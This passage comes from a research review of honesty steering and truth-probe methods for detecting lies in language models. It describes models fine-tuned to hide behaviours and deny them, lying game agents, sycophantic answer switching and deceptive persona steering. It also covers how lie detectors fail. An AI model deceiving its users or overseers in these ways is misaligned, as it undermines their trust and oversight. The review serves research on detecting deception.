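The researchers also tested the direction in a setting where no one had told the model to deceive. In the game Among Us, a few impostors try to win by lying to the other players, the crewmates. Steering only the two impostors toward honesty raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The researchers attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, neither method measurably reduces the model's ability. But target steering did reduce ability in their own MMLU results, so it may simply have made the impostors worse players. The 80% from mirror steering is better evidence that honesty caused the increase.

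AuditBench consists of models that researchers have fine-tuned to have a hidden behaviour and to deny it when asked. An AI investigator tries to discover the behaviour. It succeeded 42–44% of the time without steering, 35–39% with the honesty-steering tool that came with the benchmark, and 83–91% with the new direction and selective methods. The targets were the same, so this is good evidence that one failed attempt at honesty steering doesn't mean all attempts will fail.

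In the last test, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice. This kind of narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly on unrelated subjects too. The model's MASK score fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. Steering with the direction from the original model raised it to 79.4% with the target method and 74.6% with the mirror method, so the direction still worked after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning had also raised the rate of misaligned replies from zero to 40.7%, and steering only partly reversed this, lowering the rate to 24.2% and 20.8% respectively.

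### Where in the model to steer

Herbster and colleagues steered a single layer. In *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025) spread the steering over many layers, with its strength following a bell curve that peaks partway through the model. They tested this method on MASK with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. It did better than both no steering and single-layer steering in six of them. Llama-3.1-8B's honesty rose from 20.8% to 38.0%.

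Steering at one layer lowered honesty from 27.0% to 24.4% on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, while distributing the steering strength across layers in a bell curve raised it to 33.9%. Mistral-7B was the only model where steering at one layer worked better, raising honesty from 18.9% to 40.7%, compared with 32.9% for the bell curve. In tests on two models with the total strength held constant, the bell curve still beat even, random and block-shaped distributions.

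These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Góral and colleagues chose their settings using a quarter of MASK and then reported scores on the whole benchmark, including that quarter. Even so, no steered score given here is above 41%.

### Steering with a deceptive persona

To test whether their persona directions affect behaviour, Al Zami and colleagues steered Llama-3.3-70B toward deception in 27 role-play scenarios, each with an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. At layer 40, they added the widened persona direction to every token's activation vector, scaled to 0.3 times that vector's length. An AI grader, blind to which replies came from the steered model, scored each reply 1 for disclosing the fact, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

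The average fell from 0.48 to 0.20. The original persona direction had the same effect, and two random directions did not. But the steered replies also took on the manner of the deceptive characters, so the direction plausibly works through their speaking style. A model that talks like a spin doctor may disclose less without being less disposed to honesty in general. The evidence is also thin, with one reader, one steering strength and one reply per scenario. In an earlier run on different questions, the effect was no larger than that of random directions.

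The researchers also steered with the direction of their probe trained on the 2023 instruction pairs, which had detected instructed lies very well. Disclosure changed by only −0.09 (95% interval −0.22 to +0.04), so there may be no effect. Logistic regression alone can't explain this result, since Herbster and colleagues also used it and obtained large effects. But their training data differed, and on the same model they found steering worked best around layer 26, well before layer 40.

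### Prompting and fine-tuning as alternatives

There is little reason to alter a model's activations if asking it to be honest works just as well. Zou and colleagues found that prompts for truthfulness didn't raise TruthfulQA scores, but Ren and colleagues tested the same two sizes of Llama-2 on MASK and found that an instruction to be honest and truthful raised the honesty score by 12.2 points on the 7B model and 8.8 on the 13B model. LoRRA, which alters activations, raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points. The instruction was more effective on the smaller model and LoRRA on the larger one, but neither came close to eliminating lies.

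This is the most direct comparison available, but LoRRA changes the model's weights, so the comparison doesn't show how adding a fixed direction compares with a prompt. Góral and colleagues compared their steering with LoRRA, and steering made both models they tested more honest than LoRRA did.

Fine-tuning did better in a study by Rowan Wang and colleagues, which Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* published in November 2025. They tested honesty techniques on deliberately dishonest models, of which there were 32 according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of November 2025* (2025). General honesty fine-tuning raised the rate of honest answers from 27% to 65%, according to *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Herbster and colleagues acknowledge that steering had only a weak effect in that study, and attribute this to the data used to find the direction and the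 choice of layer. They point out that their method cut dishonesty on MASK by 60%, compared with 15% in the Anthropic work. Their AuditBench result supports this explanation, but their MASK test didn't compare steering with an honesty prompt or fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that steering is better than either.

In their first experiment, replacing the dishonest instruction with an honest one gave a score of 93, compared with 77 for the best steering with the dishonest instruction still in place. Someone who controls the prompt should therefore try changing it first. Steering is more useful when someone else wrote the instruction or when training made the model deceptive, if the user can access the activations. Steering added no measurable delay when Herbster and colleagues timed it on one conversation at a time.

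## What the direction represents: truth, belief or an instructed role

Steering shows that an honesty direction can change what a model writes, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. The direction could track whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, which role the prompt assigned, or whether the reply does what the prompt asked. These all coincide when an ordinary assistant correctly answers an ordinary question, but not when a model told to be dishonest says something true, because the statement is true but the assigned role is dishonest.

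| What the direction tracks | Told to be honest, says something true | Told to be dishonest, says something true | Told to be dishonest, says something false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statement | High | High | Low |
| Match with the model's belief | High | High | Low |
| Instructed role | High | Low | Low |
| Compliance with the instruction | High | Low | High |

The table assumes that the model's beliefs are correct. If the model mistakenly believes that Sydney is Australia's capital and honestly says so, a truth direction should score the statement low and a belief direction should score it high.

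The 2023 training statements are all true, so they cover only the first two cases, and a direction for truth or belief alone would not separate them. The role and compliance readings are both consistent with this data. The direction could also be a mixture of several features, in which case its score would depend on which feature varies most in the text being scored.

### The search for a truth direction

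Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, whose true statements Zou and colleagues borrowed, had already trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to do this without labels in 2022. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "yes" and once answered "no", and looked for a probe that gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p₊ and p₋, that make this sum small:

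(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. The second stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to both. However, these terms can't distinguish truth from any other property that exactly one of the two versions has, such as being the answer that a character in the text would give.

In "The Geometry of Truth" (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark used labelled statements about simple facts, such as which country a city is in, to find truth directions that carried over to other topics and sentence structures. These directions come from what a model has learned, not from the probing method. In "Probing the Geometry of Truth" (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers, and the AUROC of their truth probes fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

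Zou and colleagues used their separate truthfulness direction to choose answers on TruthfulQA. The table compares the percentage of correct answers with the results of standard scoring for three Llama-2 chat models. The middle column comes from asking the model to describe how truthful each option is. The ranges show how results varied across three small sets of training examples.

| Model | Standard scoring | Asking about truthfulness | Truthfulness direction |
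|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0 | 32.2 | 55.0–58.9 |
| 13B | 35.9 | 50.3 | 49.6–54.2 |
| 70B | 29.9 | 59.2 | 65.9–69.8 |

They concluded that the low standard scores are largely due to dishonesty. Their results for the largest model count against this, because simply asking the 70B model to rate answers closes roughly three quarters of the gap between standard scoring and the best direction. A model that rates the right answer highest when asked is hardly hiding it, so its low standard score more likely reflects how common the misconceptions are. The 7B model fits their view better, since asking it gained about one point and the direction gained more than 20, but it may simply be bad at rating answers.

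### Why negation breaks truth probes

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers fail on negated statements. A classifier trained on sentences like "Paris is in France" may have learned only that Paris and France are associated, in which case it will also label "Paris is not in France" as true.

Lennart Bürger and colleagues explained the failure in 2024 with two directions instead of one. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. In simplified form, the activations are

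h = μ + τg + τps

where μ is an average, g is a general truth direction and s is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. With affirmative statements, p is always 1, so the difference of means points along g + s. True and false negated statements differ along g − s instead. The gap between them, as the affirmative probe measures it, is therefore proportional to

(g + s) · (g − s) = |g|² − |s|²

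If s is longer than g, the probe ranks negated statements backwards. Training on both kinds of statement cancels s and leaves g.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) shows that the relative strength of the general and reversing directions depends on the layer. In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on affirmative statements was almost perfect on affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones. At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and the general direction about 10%. Each explained about a third at layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied, and the general direction explained more than the reversing one in deeper layers. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe a stage in the model's processing.

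Bao and colleagues attribute probes' failure on negated statements more to the model than to the probe. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded for all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They set a low bar for success, counting any AUROC above 0.5. They also tested each model at only one layer. For the 8B model, that layer was close to the one where the two directions are equally strong, so a probe at a deeper layer might have done better.

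Negation isn't the only obstacle. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about whether two cities are in a given country and tested it on claims about how many of five cities are. It scored 0.57, although a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original in the early and middle layers. (They tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, and only on statements that the models read, not on answers they gave.)

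### The truthfulness spectrum

Some researchers have found truth probes that transfer widely, while others have found almost unrelated directions for different tasks. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (February 2026) argues that both findings can be right because a model has truth directions of every degree of generality, from ones that work for all kinds of truth to ones that work for a single kind.

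The researchers tested five types of truth, mainly on Llama-3.3-70B. Four consist of paired true and false statements: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level"), logical (if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C) and fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"). For the fifth type, ethical truth, the model's turn contains a judgment that an action is wrong or not wrong.

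They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lies, they recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a biography of an expert user who prefers a particular answer. Switching to the user's answer counts as a lie. In the honest control, the same expert prefers the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

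Some of these switches may not be lies, because a physics professor's opinion is evidence. The model switched more often when it had been unsure or wrong, as we would also expect if it were changing its mind. However, the probe results were similar when the analysis included only questions the model had originally answered correctly.

The expectation-inverted data use the 2023 instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person, followed by a true or false statement. The researchers label the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods. If honesty means asserting what one believes, those labels are backwards, but the data still include true statements that follow an instruction to be dishonest, which can be used to distinguish the rival interpretations of the direction.

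Probes trained on any of the five truth types transferred well to the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie. On the expectation-inverted data, a probe that tracked only truth should score close to 0, because it would rank true statements as honest when the labels mark them as dishonest. A probe that tracked whether the model met the user's expectations should score close to 1. The result fits neither, so the instruction to be dishonest seems to blur the difference between true and false that these probes rely on.

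A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, so a general direction can exist even when a probe fails to transfer. Suppose that in one domain true statements sit at (1, 3) and false ones at (−1, −3). A difference-of-means probe trained there points along (1, 3). In a second domain, the first coordinate is still 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, but the second varies at random between −3 and 3. The probe's AUROC there is only about 0.6, although the direction (1, 0) separates both domains perfectly. The probe weights the second coordinate more heavily because that coordinate differed more between true and false statements in the first domain.

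The joint probe had training examples from every domain, so its success doesn't show that it would catch a new kind of lie. It also can't be tracking truth alone, because true statements are labeled as honest in most of the data but as lies after the dishonest instruction. The researchers suggest that the probe may be a blend of narrower directions.

The researchers found narrower directions, each specific to one domain. They removed the general directions from the activations and trained new probes on single domains. These probes worked well in their own domain but were near chance elsewhere. The similarity between a probe's direction and that of a probe trained on the target domain predicted how well the first probe would transfer. Ordinary cosine similarity explained 56% of the variation in transfer, while a version weighted by the covariance of the test data explained 98%. The 98% figure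 is less surprising than it looks, because the weighted version is mathematically the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

The general direction was worse for steering than the domain-specific ones. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, since an increase of 0.05 multiplies the odds of the correct answer by about 1.05. They were smallest when the model initially preferred the wrong answer, so steering mostly reinforced what it already got right. The questions test factual knowledge, which puts a direction trained partly on sycophancy at a disadvantage.

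Training a base model to be a chat assistant seems to make it represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. Probes trained on four of the truth types detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The researchers suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but they haven't shown that the change in representation causes the behaviour. In Qwen models, the pattern appeared only when they constrained the probes more strongly.

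### Truth or the expected answer

A probe that works perfectly on cooperative conversations can fail completely when the model lies, even if the activations still encode the truth. Jayabahu (2026) demonstrates this in *The Truth Was Never Gone* with a game in which the prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell the bit to an ally and the opposite to a rival.

In conversations with allies, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same, so a probe trained only on them could be tracking either. With rivals they are always opposite, so the probe's AUROC for the truth and its AUROC for the required answer add up to 1. Jayabahu rewarded a Gemma-2-9B model for playing well until it lied to every rival. At the final layer, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations,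 so the true bit could still be read from them, though an auditor with only the ally-trained probe might have concluded that the model had stopped representing it.

That probe had more training data, and it may only be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. The model also may not use the information the probe found, since adding the probe's direction to the activations made at most 2 of 1,000 lies truthful.

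The 2023 honesty pairs have a similar ambiguity, because a true statement complies with the instruction to be honest and violates the instruction to be dishonest. Von Klinski and colleagues tested the 2023 direction on Llama-3.3-70B with data that separate these properties. They had the model answer factual questions both as an ordinary assistant and as 15 characters with false beliefs, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed both sets of answers under the character's prompt, so that a detector couldn't rely on differences between prompts. In three further tests, the wrong answer has a property that usually accompanies the correct one, and the correct answer lacks it. In the compliance test, for example, the prompt requires square brackets, so the correct answer to 7 + 6, "(13)", breaks the instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

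The table gives the AUROC for ranking correct answers above wrong ones. The logistic-regression probe is the one from Apollo Research.

| Test | 2023 direction | Logistic regression | New probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answer under its own prompt | 0.921 | 0.862 | 0.980 |
| All answers under the character's prompt | 0.824 | 0.438 | 0.976 |
| Earlier examples make the wrong answer more likely | 0.588 | 0.399 | 1.000 |
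| The character privately believes the wrong answer | 1.000 | 0.747 | 1.000 |
| The correct answer breaks a formatting rule | 0.069 | 0.170 | 1.000 |

A mixture that includes both truth and compliance fits the 2023 direction's results better than any of the simple readings. If the direction tracked only the assigned role, it would score about 0.5 when both answers share a prompt, but it scores 0.824. If it tracked only truth, it wouldn't prefer "[11]" to "(13)". Compliance explains that preference but not the 0.824, since the correct answers are the ones that break character. The logistic-regression probe gave very different results from nearly the same training data, so the training data alone don't seem to determine which mixture a method will find, although the probe also read an earlier layer.

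Von Klinski and colleagues built the new probe from simple true and false statements, plus questions that the model was instructed to answer wrongly. Its perfect scores on the last three tests are unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data to remove those shortcuts. Its 0.976 on the characters' answers is more impressive. But other shortcuts probably remain. On Gemma 4, an older probe scored almost perfectly on the last three tests but only 0.171 when both answers shared the character's prompt.

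### Whether the labelled lies are lies

All these comparisons depend on labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that these labels are often unreliable. They want to detect strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief to achieve something. Labelling an example requires knowing what the model believes and wants.

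Smith and colleagues take one example from MASK, the benchmark on which steering produced large gains. The model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answers that they are, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also describes its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as if it were writing a story. Smith and colleagues doubt that Gemini is trying to fool anyone, just as an actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to fool the audience. When they asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, though the question may have made the artificiality more obvious. If they are right, some of the honesty gained by steering on MASK may come from the model no longer playing the role.

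A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept saying it was Qwen under ordinary questioning, although strong evidence to the contrary could change its answer. When they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. They conclude that the prompt without "pretend" probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which would make "I am Qwen" an honest mistake. A benchmark that compares this answer with Gemini's answer under a neutral prompt would count it as a lie.

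One proposed solution is to ignore intent and detect statements that the model believes to be false. Smith and colleagues reply that this runs into the same problems, because researchers would still need to know what the model believes in that context and decide whether fiction counts as false.

The reply is correct but seems too pessimistic about plain facts. Von Klinski and colleagues use the same behavioural proxy for belief as Al Zami and colleagues, but apply it to the default assistant, so flat-earth claims count as lies even when the model is playing a flat-earther. This gives usable labels but also flags harmless role-play. It doesn't help with the secret agent, whose documents exist only in the story, or with a model that misleads people using true statements.

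Some evidence also suggests that role-play usually doesn't change a model's factual beliefs. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, applied truth probes to models playing historical figures, on a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B to play a character added only 0.05 to the score of falsehoods that the character would have believed. Fine-tuning that made the model broadly misaligned added 0.28 to the score of falsehoods about historical atrocities, so training can change more than how a model speaks. But these results are evidence about belief only if truth probes measure belief, which is part of the dispute.

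Actions are better evidence of what a model believes, and *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used them to check some of its labels. The researchers trained 13 models with hidden behaviours that the models deny when asked. One believes that its user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating her words into French and mentions her gender in its private reasoning, yet it tells her that it has no information about her gender, which is a known falsehood by almost any standard. With lies and honest answers weighted equally, the Apollo Research activation probe and an older detector based on answer probabilities had median accuracies of about 50% across the 13 models, which is chance. A new probe, applied after the model is asked whether it lied, reached 65%. A second language model that read the private reasoning reached 82%, but the researchers had selected models whose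 reasoning revealed their beliefs.
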